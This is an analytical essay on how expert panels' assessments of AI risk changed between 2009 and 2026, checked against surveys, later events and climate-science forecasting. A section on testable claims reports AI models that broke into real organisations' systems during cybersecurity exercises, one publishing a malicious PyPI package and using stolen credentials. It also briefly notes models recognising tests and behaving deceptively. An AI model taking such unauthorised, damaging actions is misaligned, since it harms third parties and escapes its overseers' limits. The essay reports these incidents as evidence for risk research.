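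The sharpest public criticism of the ban on recommendations came from reporters at the launch. A reporter from Al Jazeera asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release. Another, from the news agency AFP, said that climate scientists had spent years explaining the science without giving advice, and that "it didn't work".

Bengio answered that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts, and gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example. Ressa added that a report without prescriptions was usable in "Washington and Beijing and Manila". Their argument is reasonable, particularly for a panel the United States had opposed, but such a report leaves governments free to praise the science and do nothing.

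The panel also made statements that amount to recommendations. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that the "most urgent governance shift required" was from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it. The two co-chairs went further in a joint message, warning that the race for competitive advantage was "leading the world into risks", according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*. Like Bengio's remark about guarantees, this was a personal statement, and the co-chairs were not speaking for the other 38 members.

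The panel planned thematic briefs on subjects including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of AI governance, but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, in time for the second dialogue in New York that May.

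## Why the assessments changed

In 2009 a subgroup of the AAAI's panel advised researchers to tell the public that a large-scale loss of control was unlikely. In 2026 the UN's panel wrote that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems were lacking. New evidence may explain the difference, but the two panels also had different members, questions and pressures.

The table below compares what ten texts say about the gravest danger each discusses. For three of them, it covers only part of the text: the safety chapter of AAAI (2025), the passages on control and catastrophe in the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026), and the twelve takeaways of the 2026 AI100 report.

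| Text | Danger | Period | Likelihood | Evidence | Disagreement | Advice on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI, 2009 | Large-scale loss of control | None given | "Low" | Slow progress of the field | "Overall" view, no count | Reassure the public; study verification |
| AI100, 2016 | Threat to humankind | "Imminent" | No cause for concern | No machine has lasting goals of its own | Extreme views played down | Avoid poorly informed regulation |
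| AI100, 2021 | Loss of meaningful control | None given | None given | A book; research on badly stated goals | None printed | None in that passage |
| House of Lords, 2024 | Existential risk | 3 and 10 years | Very low | Testimony, submissions | One agreed text | Attend to nearer risks |
| International AI Safety Report, May 2024 | Loss of control | Current systems; future open | Negligible now; experts split on the future | Theory, small examples | Rival views described | None, by rule |
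| The same, January 2025 | Loss of control | Next several years | Experts split | Modest gains in relevant abilities | Rival views described | None, by rule |
| AAAI, 2025 | Machines take control | None given | None given | Theoretical argument | Two camps described | More research |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Loss of control | Current systems | Necessary abilities still lacking | Models that recognise tests | Rival views described | None, by rule |
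| UN panel, 2026 | Catastrophic outcomes | None given | "May" | Benchmarks, laboratory cases | No dissents printed | None, by mandate |
| AI100, 2026 | Unnamed risks from science fiction | "Now emerging" | None given | None in the takeaways | None in the takeaways | More attention to ethics |

Wherever the panels gave a likelihood, it was low, and none of their warnings came with a probability. Much of the change between 2009 and 2026 is therefore that panels stopped reassuring readers. That is a smaller step than saying a disaster is likely, and a varied group can agree to it more easily.

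### New evidence

When panels revised their assessments of misuse, they nearly always cited something that had happened, such as the scams Conitzer and Russell described or the state-associated attackers in the reports by Bengio's team. Any competent panel, whoever its members were, would have had to write something different about misuse in 2026 than in 2009.

The evidence cited for loss of control is thinner and more recent. The 2021 AI100 panel cited a book. Conitzer and Russell relied mainly on an argument that Turing sketched in 1951. Panels cited little experimental work until 2025, when the Californian group pointed to reward hacking and deceptive behaviour in safety tests, and Bengio's team pointed to models that recognise when they are being tested.

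Bengio attributes the change to new evidence. In *Yoshua Bengio*, a February 2026 interview in Transformer, he said that a number of concerns "were only theoretical until this year". The interviewer lists early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness (a model's ability to tell what circumstances it is in). But the real-world case Bengio mentioned was misuse, with people directing the system. A group allegedly sponsored by the Chinese state used Anthropic's programming agent for cyberattacks.

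An argument from 1951 could persuade a panel in 2025 and not in 2009 because it applies only to very capable machines. A researcher who thinks such machines are a century away can accept every step and still not worry. New capabilities can therefore change a panel's view of loss of control even if no such loss has occurred.

Selman described an early stage of this change in 2015, when he said that more AI researchers had come to see human-level AI and beyond as approaching. He still listed two important unknowns, common sense and the deeper meaning of language, and illustrated them with a sentence about a large ball that crashed through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". People know at once that "it" refers to the table, but a computer that only analyses grammar can't tell. Language models have since learned to handle sentences like this, so researchers who had expected the obstacle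 to slow progress had good reason to revise their forecasts.

### Different people

Experts on AI differ so much that whoever convenes a panel could get almost any assessment by choosing the right members. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, a 2025 survey of AI experts, gives estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe that range from effectively zero, by Yann LeCun, to 99%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

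The panels had few members in common, according to their published lists. Five of the 17 authors listed in *AI100 Study Panel Report 2016* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) had also served on the 2009 panel, whose members are listed in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*: Oren Etzioni, Sarit Kraus, David Parkes, Peter Stone and Milind Tambe. Of AI100's 17 authors in 2021, only Craig Boutilier had served on the 2009 panel and only Julie Shah on the 2016 panel. Toby Walsh served in both 2021 and 2026. The newcomers in 2026 included Lucie Flek of the University of Bonn, Iryna Gurevych of the Technical University of Darmstadt and Iyad Rahwan, the three authors working in Germany according to Informationsdienst Wissenschaft's *AI100 Langzeitstudie untersucht, wie sich KI entwickelt hat* (2026).

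Only one of the 17 panelists carried over from the 2016 report to the 2021 report, so the difference between the two is almost no evidence of whether individuals changed their minds. Chance differences in who served could noticeably change the tone. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) found that 38% of researchers surveyed in 2023 put at least a 10% chance on advanced AI having extremely bad results. If that share had never changed and AI100 had drawn 17 names at random from the field, researchers with that view would make up a majority of the panel about 15% of the time, and there would be three or fewer of them about 6% of the time.

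Panel members are not chosen at random, and self-selection can affect a panel's estimates far more than chance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on existential risk from AI put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average before the event. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%.

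A more worried group does not seem to have taken over AI100. Barbara Grosz chaired the standing committee for the first report, Stone for the second and, according to AI100, Sheila McIlraith for the third. All three had been on the 2009 panel, yet the reports moved away from its tone.

Stuart Russell is the clearest example of a change in membership. He criticised the 2016 AI100 report from outside and chaired the AAAI's safety chapter with Conitzer in 2025. The chapter's argument about badly specified objectives is essentially the one he published in 2014, so the text changed partly because he was now writing it. But his appointment was not independent of opinion in the field. Grace and colleagues presented his argument to researchers in several surveys, and respondents in 2022 and 2023 rated the problem as more important, more urgent and harder than respondents in 2016 had.

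Few panelists have said in print that they changed their own minds. Selman described the new mood of 2015 but didn't say outright that he shared it. The National Academies' second committee on work came closer when it faulted the forecasts of an earlier committee led by the same two people, but its subject was employment.

### Different questions

AI100's statements of 2016 and 2026 can both be true, because a risk can be "emerging" without being "imminent". The later panel also had a wider brief than the earlier one, which covered life in a North American city.

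A less obvious change is the addition of a standing question about the most pressing dangers of AI, to which a panel can hardly answer "none". If Stanford had asked the first panel about the most pressing dangers and the third whether humankind faced an imminent threat, the two reports might have been much more alike.

The surveys by Grace and colleagues suggest how much wording can matter. The team asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. These are nearly the same event, but the 2023 forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. The form of the question also had an effect. Researchers who named a year for a given probability expected the first event in 17 years, while those who gave a probability for a given year expected it in 34.

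Rewording a question can shift a forecast by 69 years, whereas the forecast for machines that can do every task moved by 14 years between 2016 and 2023. A difference between two loosely worded reports is therefore weak evidence that experts changed their beliefs.

The change of question can't fully explain the change in assessments. The 2021 and 2026 panels answered the same standing questions, but the 2026 panel made firmer claims in its takeaways about fake media, cyberattacks and war. Those are also the subjects on which the most had happened between the two reports.

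### Outside pressure

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The following March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and Russell signed both. The Bletchley Park summit took place in November 2023.

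The 2021 AI100 report appeared before ChatGPT and the letters, so they can't explain why its panel wrote about losing control. They do help to explain why so many reports on the subject followed. Governments that had given loss of control little attention began paying for reports on it. Britain's Government Office for Science began its research in April 2023, the month after the first letter, and the summit led to the International AI Safety Report.

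But commissioning a report on a danger does not determine its conclusions. The 2024 interim edition was written for a summit on AI safety, yet it called the risk of losing control of current systems negligible. The National Academies committee did not take up loss of control, although its sponsor, Open Philanthropy, was interested in catastrophic risk.

The pressure changed direction in 2025, when governments began to drop the word "safety". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that February and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The summits also dropped the word and were called the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. According to Smith, one takeaway from Wooldridge's panel was that states increasingly frame AI governance in terms of national security.

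The passages on loss of control did not become milder after February 2025, which suggests that panels did not simply write what their sponsors wanted. Bengio's team reported more evidence of models recognising tests, although the US government had by then declined to back the text. Sponsor influence on the choice of subjects is harder to rule out. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* names the AI Security Institute as the publisher of the 2026 edition, which dropped the sections on bias, privacy and copyright. The writers gave their own reason for the narrower scope, but the order of events is what one would expect if the institute's new priorities had some influence.

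### What surveys of researchers show

Surveys can serve as a rough control because they reach far more people than a panel and can repeat the same question. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led a series of surveys with almost identical wording. The 2022 survey ran from June to early August and received replies from 738 researchers who had published at two leading conferences. In October 2023, Grace and her colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at any of six venues, and 2,778 (15%) took part.

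The survey asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent then assigned probabilities totaling 100% to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Result | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
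| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year by which they have a 50% chance of doing every occupation better | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Share who want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

ChatGPT and the open letters came out between the last two survey waves. In the later wave, researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task 13 years sooner than they had in the earlier one, but they did not consider this outcome more dangerous. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, while the mean fell from 14% to 9% and the share who gave at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Grace and colleagues had added four venues to the later wave, but they found that respondents from those venues held similar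 opinions to the others.

Several details of the survey make it less likely that alarmed researchers were the keenest to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* reports that the invitation didn't mention risk, that the organisers paid respondents, and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% when asked directly about extinction or permanent disempowerment.

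If, as that last result suggests, people who have barely considered the matter give the same number as everybody else, 5% may just be what a person writes for "small, but not nothing". The *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* survey also found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. The median could therefore stay fixed even if the best-informed researchers changed their views a good deal.

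The differences between surveys are larger than any trend within Grace and colleagues' series. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013 put the chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome from superintelligence at about one in three. A 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, which Grace and colleagues cite, had a median of 2% for "extremely bad" alone.

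The newest figures come from a standing panel of experts and forecasters who answered questions between 19 May and 10 June 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave these chances of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years:

| Progress in AI by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
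| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If the risk from moderate progress falls between these, the overall estimate for the century is between 2% and 10%. That range includes Grace's 5%, though the two questions differ in the outcome, the period and the people asked. These figures don't show that experts' estimates of the worst outcomes rose nearly as much as the panels' language changed.

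The experts were much more pessimistic about smaller disasters. They gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. They gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. A panel can fairly call such risks "emerging" without believing that extinction has become more likely.

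The stable median also casts doubt on the 2016 report as a record of what researchers thought. Stone's panel found no cause for concern about an imminent threat, but in the same year the typical survey respondent already put a 5% chance on advanced AI turning out extremely badly, with an outcome as bad as extinction. The two statements don't conflict, because the panel wrote about the near future and the survey question set no time limit. Still, a reader of the panel's report would not have guessed that the panel's colleagues saw this much risk. Some of the apparent growth in alarm is therefore concern that already existed in 2016 and that later panels put into print.

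Researchers can also hold views that support either tone. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 55% of those asked thought that people's worries about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. A panel of such researchers could honestly write that the public is misinformed or that the danger deserves serious study, depending on what they chose to stress.

Earlier arrival dates matter even when the 5% risk estimate stays the same. Multiplying it by a 50% chance that the machines arrive by 2047 gives a 2.5% chance that they arrive by then and the long-run result is extremely bad. With the 2016 figures, the chance did not reach 2.5% until 2061. This calculation assumes that early arrival is no more dangerous than late arrival, but the 2026 forecasters thought rapid progress was about five times as dangerous. A panel that had come to expect rapid progress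 therefore had reason to sound more worried.

That can't explain the revision of 2021, because the expected date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. Over the same period, the share of researchers who wanted more work on safety rose from 49% to 68%, and the median estimate of the chance of an extremely good outcome halved. Loss of control seems to have become a respectable subject before researchers thought it was closer or more likely.

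### Weighing the causes

The clearest test would be to ask the same people the same question twice. Only one of the revisions below was made this way.

| Revision | People | Question | New evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI100, 2016 to 2021, on control | One of 17 stayed | Changed | A book and research; no incident |
| AI100, 2021 to 2026 | Mostly new | Same standing questions | Military use; nothing for the unnamed risks |
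| AAAI, 2009 to 2025 | Seven of 24 had served before | Changed | Cases of misuse; mainly argument on control |
| National Academies on work, 2017 to 2024 | Same two leaders | Nearly the same | Language models |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 to 2026 | Same chair | Narrower | Laboratory results, real attacks |
| California, March to June 2025 | Same group | Same | Companies' tests of new models |

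The Californian academics, the one group that fits, cited new test results. Bengio's team and the National Academies' committee on work, which also had some continuity, cited new things that AI systems had done. So experts revise their reports when the evidence changes, at least about misuse, jobs and, since 2025, some of the abilities that a loss of control would require.

The 2021 revision looks different. No incident prompted the sentence on control, and researchers' estimates in Grace's surveys had not changed. But AI100 had replaced nearly the whole panel and asked a new question, and these changes, together with a more tolerant attitude to the subject, are enough to explain the revision.

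Newspapers are most likely to quote the 2016 and 2026 statements about humankind and science fiction, but these are the hardest to interpret because the panel's members, the question and the technology all changed between them. Evidence probably accounts for most of what the 2026 panel wrote about cyberattacks, war and fake media. We can't tell how much each change contributed to the statement about unnamed risks from science fiction, because in its takeaway the panel doesn't identify the risks or explain what persuaded it that they were emerging.

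## Panel statements checked against later events

The 2026 AI100 panel's statement about risks from science fiction is hard to explain, and it is also hard to test because it doesn't name the risks. Other panels were more specific, and some of their statements can now be checked against later events.

### What can be checked

Some panel statements are easy to test because they include a date. In February 2024, for instance, the House of Lords committee judged that existential risks were almost certain not to materialise within three years. Others include a measurable condition, such as the 2016 White House report's milestone of a robot that matches a person at the full range of housework. A claim that AI systems can't do something is also easy to test, since one success refutes it.

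Horvitz and Selman's "low likelihood" of a large-scale loss of control is much harder to score. Suppose that in 2009 an optimist had put the chance of such a loss by the end of 2026 at 1%, and a pessimist had put it at 20%. No such loss has happened, an outcome to which the optimist gave a 99% chance and the pessimist 80%, so the evidence favours the optimist by only 99 to 80. Someone who initially found the two estimates equally credible should now give the optimist's a 55% chance of being the right one. If people had lost control, the evidence would have favoured the pessimist by 20 to 1.

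Scoring such estimates properly would require many independent histories, but there is only one. If the pessimist's 20% estimate were right, 20 histories would contain four disasters on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1%.

Setting a date doesn't solve this problem. The Lords' three years end in about two months, no existential catastrophe has occurred, and their judgement will almost certainly hold. But someone who put the risk at 10% in 2024 would also have expected no catastrophe. In addition, people can check a forecast about extinction only if extinction hasn't happened.

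The table gives verdicts on nine statements.

| Statement | Later events | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI panel, 2009: people might one day use AI for malicious software and other attacks | Criminals and state-associated hackers use AI | Held |
| AI100, 2016: machines with lasting goals of their own unlikely in the near future | No clear case, though AI models have done damage while pursuing assigned tasks | Held |
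| AI100, 2016: autonomous transport will "soon be commonplace" | Driverless taxis in some cities | Failed |
| AI100, 2016: cost and technical limits will keep robots to narrow uses | Still largely true | Held so far |
| House of Lords, 2024: almost certainly no existential catastrophe within three years | None by early December 2026 | Open until February 2027 |
| International AI Safety Report, January 2025: AI can do "low- and medium-complexity" cyber tasks | Far more capable attacks within a year | Held, then overtaken |
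| National Academies, March 2025: AI tools can't design a new virus | Researchers made AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria | Failed |
| AAAI survey, 2025: scaling unlikely to produce AGI | Large advances, but no agreed case of AGI | Open |
| AI100, November 2026: scaling is meeting limits | Too recent to judge | Open |

### Malicious software and machines with goals

Horvitz and Selman's 2009 warning about malicious uses of AI has come true. In November 2025, Dave Smith reported in Fortune that Anthropic had stopped what the company called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mainly by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted over the following months, including hacking, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse.

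The 2009 warning had no deadline, so later events could confirm it but not disprove it. It still deserves some credit because the chairs named hostile governments as possible attackers before there was any evidence of a threat.

The 2016 claim about machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" is harder to test, because researchers can't observe a goal directly. The best evidence comes from safety tests that went wrong. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic found that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during four cybersecurity exercises. Each model had to retrieve secret information from a target machine. It was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

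Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It tried to get money for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. When that failed, it found a disposable email service, opened an account on PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It kept writing that it was in a simulation. Researchers then replayed parts of the episode with stronger signs that the internet was real, and the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

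Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked anyway. It assumed the target was part of the exercise because the company's name matched that of the fictional target.

Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between models and no attempt to escape oversight. On that evidence, the 2016 claim about the near future has held for ten years, which is longer than most people would take that phrase to mean. But the claim was a poor basis for reassurance, because these models did damage while pursuing goals people had given them.

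Anthropic was judging its own products when its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September the company had changed its mind and thought it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. It has since agreed to let METR investigate independently. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate case in which testers at Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online.

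### Cars and robots

The 2016 AI100 panel wrote that autonomous transport would "soon be commonplace" and that driverless vehicles might enter daily life so suddenly that the public would need time to adjust (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016, *Transportation (Annotated)*). Ten years later, companies sell driverless taxi rides in several American cities, but people still do almost all the driving. The forecast that autonomous transport would soon be commonplace has failed if "soon" meant within a decade.

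Other forecasts run to 2030. AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016) predicted that by then self-driving vehicles would make traffic jams and parking problems obsolete, and that a typical North American city was likely to have flying vehicles. With four years left, the first forecast looks very unlikely to come true. The second might, if small delivery drones count as flying vehicles.

The same panel was more careful about robots. It expected them to deliver packages and clean offices, but thought that technical constraints and the high cost of reliable mechanical parts would limit them to narrow uses "for the foreseeable future". That forecast has been good so far because the panel took the difficulty of building reliable hardware seriously. It knew of the same difficulty with cars but seems to have expected engineers to overcome it quickly.

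### What AI systems could not do

In January 2025, Bengio's team wrote that AI could carry out cyber tasks of low and medium complexity. This fairly described the evidence they had, but it was out of date within a year. Anthropic reported an AI-run cyberattack in November 2025, and in January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during an exercise.

Bengio's late note on OpenAI's o3 records another wrong expectation about abstract reasoning. OpenAI announced the model's result on 20 December 2024, fifteen days after the report's writing ended.

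The team's judgement that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control has held up better. Anthropic argued in August 2026 that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

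Jurkovic and colleagues based their fairly brief review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but the reviewers say that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the danger that AI might speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had chosen as an early warning. The panels' judgement about loss of control has therefore held, but largely because the models aren't yet capable enough to cause it, and that reason will probably stop applying as they improve.

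New research contradicted the National Academies' judgement on viruses six months after it was published. In September 2025 Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues published *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, which described using two AI models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. Both models already existed when the Academies published their report in March, so the judgement may have been wrong at the time, though nobody had yet shown this.

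The failure matters less for biosecurity than it might seem, because King and colleagues started from a well-known virus with only about 5,400 letters in its genome. The virus that causes Covid-19 has about 30,000. Evo's developers had also left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data. This fits the Academies committee's view that data are the main limit. Whether AI tools can design a new virus capable of causing a pandemic is still unknown.

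### Doubts about scaling

For at least ten years, panels have doubted the dominant method in AI. The 2016 AI100 panel expected researchers to notice the "inevitable limitations of purely end-to-end deep learning approaches" and to revive some older forms of AI. Most respondents to the AAAI's 2025 question about scaling were also sceptical. But according to Lucy Smith, the 2026 AI100 panel credited scaling with the main advances of the previous five years. Anyone who had acted on the 2016 doubt would have missed most of those advances.

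Whether the survey respondents were right remains an open question, despite AI's recent results in mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem about points in a plane, and The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable model had shown that the Jacobian conjecture in algebra is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao judged it highly unlikely that the counterexample had been found by brute force.

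However, AGI requires skill at most cognitive tasks, not only mathematics. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks that June, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But it misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success in a more open-ended research task. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Even a system that could do so would not show that scale alone is enough for AGI, since today's models also depend on new methods of training for reasoning.

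The 2026 AI100 panel's statement that scaling is "running into data and compute constraints" is less than a month old. Stanford HAI (2026) reported in its AI Index earlier that year that capability was not levelling off, and METR found Mythos 5 roughly on trend. Neither finding contradicts the panel, which expected progress to continue by other means.

To test the panel's claim, outsiders would need to know how much of each new model's improvement came from larger training runs, and companies keep much of this information secret. METR had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Even with access to the evidence, researchers at both organizations were uncertain how to interpret much of it.

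### How old the evidence is on publication

A panel's evidence is always somewhat out of date when its report comes out. METR found that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, which gives a rough idea of how much the delay matters.

| Report | End of evidence | Published | Delay | Growth in task length during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | 5 December 2024 | 29 January 2025 | 55 days | 20–37% |
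| UN panel, preliminary report | At least April 2026 | July 2026 | About 2 months | 22–41% |
| AI100, third report | Writing workshop in early 2026 | 10 November 2026 | Up to about 8 months | 120–300% |

Only the first delay is exact. For the UN panel, the table uses the Firefox bug figures for April 2026, which are among the latest data in the panel's report. The AI100 panel revised its text after the workshop and presumably added newer material, so its real delay was shorter than the table shows. The growth figures describe software tasks, and danger may not grow at the same rate.

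The time after publication matters more for most readers. Someone who consulted the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report just before its successor appeared was relying on evidence 14 months old. In that time, the length of tasks AI systems could complete would have grown between fourfold and elevenfold. Bengio's team partly filled the gap with two updates, but AI100's readers normally wait five years for a new report. The gap may also be widening. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier.

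The break-in by the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 took place in January 2026, shortly before Bengio and colleagues published their second full edition. Anthropic missed it in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, and found it only in August, so no panel publishing in February could have taken it into account.

### Did the errors run in one direction?

The two statements that failed were wrong in opposite directions. AI100 expected driverless transport too early, and the National Academies thought AI-designed viruses were further off than they were. If the cyber statement of January 2025 counts as a third error because it became outdated so quickly, then two of the three errors were underestimates of AI. This is not evidence of bias, since at least two of any three errors must be in the same direction. Even three errors in the same direction would occur by chance a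 quarter of the time.

Perhaps panels expect too much of machines that move and too little of software. The National Academies' 2017 committee on work also overestimated self-driving vehicles and underestimated language models. But Erik Brynjolfsson helped lead that committee and sat on the 2016 AI100 panel, so the two forecasts about vehicles are not fully independent.

The form of a statement also affects which errors can be found. A claim that AI can't do something is proved wrong only when AI does it, so every such error will make a panel look too cautious. A forecast that a product will arrive by a certain date can make a panel look too optimistic about the technology if the product is late. A collection with more claims of one kind will therefore make the panels look biased even if they weren't.

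These nine statements are not a random sample either. They come from reports containing hundreds of claims, and were easy to find partly because people already knew how some of them had turned out. A fairer test would be to list every checkable statement in a report before looking up what happened, then score them all.

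## How much weight a panel's consensus deserves

Nine hand-picked statements are too few to show whether AI panels tend to understate or exaggerate danger. Climate science is the best place to look for evidence about how expert panels err, because the IPCC has published joint forecasts since 1990, long enough for researchers to compare them with measured temperatures and sea levels.

### Erring on the side of least drama

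Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, reviewed earlier comparisons of forecasts with observations and found that climate scientists had more often erred towards caution than towards the alarmism sceptics often accuse them of. In 2001, for example, the IPCC predicted that sea level would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but it rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006.

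Brysse and colleagues call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint, so they ask for stronger evidence for alarming conclusions than for dull ones. They are also criticized more for false alarms than for understating risks. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The chemistry was sound, but the late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, and a spokesman said it would issue no further press release until it had "a complete story to tell". An Arctic hole comparable to those seen in some years over Antarctica did form in 2011.

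A panel can also understate a danger by leaving out what it can't calculate. Before the IPCC's 2007 report, observers saw parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than models predicted. The IPCC no longer trusted the models on this point, but nobody had published a good alternative. It assumed that the ice would keep flowing into the sea much as before, and gave a range of 18 to 59 cm for sea-level rise by 2100. Soon afterwards, some individual scientists published estimates of up to two metres. The IPCC had explained the omission, but anyone who saw only the range would have missed it. An AI panel leaves a similar gap if it gives no likelihood for loss of control because nobody knows how to calculate one.

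The case for "least drama" rests on only a handful of comparisons by Brysse and colleagues, and the IPCC's first report counts against it because it overestimated both warming and sea-level rise. Restraint is also only one possible explanation for low forecasts. If the climate responds to warming in sudden jumps, forecasts will lag behind it even if forecasters show no restraint.

The four researchers who wrote the 2013 paper later joined three others to write *Discerning Experts* (2019), a book about official assessments of acid rain, ozone depletion and sea-level rise. It examines how experts deliberate, how the way an assessment is managed affects their judgements, and what can cause systematic errors. The US National Research Council alone produces more than 200 assessments a year, according to Local NPR for the Cape, Coast & Islands' *Experts Assessing Experts* (2019). Because four of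 the book's seven authors also wrote the 2013 paper, the book is not independent confirmation of it.

### What readers make of "very unlikely"

Readers can misinterpret even a well-judged finding. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked them to estimate the probability that the IPCC's authors had in mind for each. One group saw only the words. A second could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. A third saw the IPCC's numerical range next to each probability term, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

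The IPCC uses "very unlikely" for a probability below 10%. In the two groups that saw no numbers in the text, the median reader took it to mean 33%. A quarter of the volunteers put "very likely" below 70%, although the IPCC means more than 90%. Giving readers the table of definitions helped only a little. Printing numbers in the sentence helped more, reducing the share of estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%.

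The wording of the test may have added some confusion. The experimenters rewrote four sentences to get enough examples of "unlikely", and three of these contained a double negative, but they found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

People outside Illinois also read the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Budescu, Por and colleagues tested 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014). Budescu's *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (2016) reports that this held in every sample, with almost 11,000 valid responses in total.

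Describing probabilities in words makes small risks look bigger and large ones look smaller. A panel that called an AI catastrophe "very unlikely" to reassure people could leave half of them thinking the chance was one in three. If it called serious cyberattacks "very likely", some readers would take that to mean little more than "probably". Readers of an AI panel's report usually have no table that defines these terms.

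### Where the climate comparison breaks down

AI researchers have no agreed theory that predicts what a more capable system will do, whereas climate scientists can derive warming from physical laws. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) states that scientific consensus on the risks was "still being forged" and that in many cases it therefore offers no confident view. A panel can hardly weaken a consensus that researchers have not reached.

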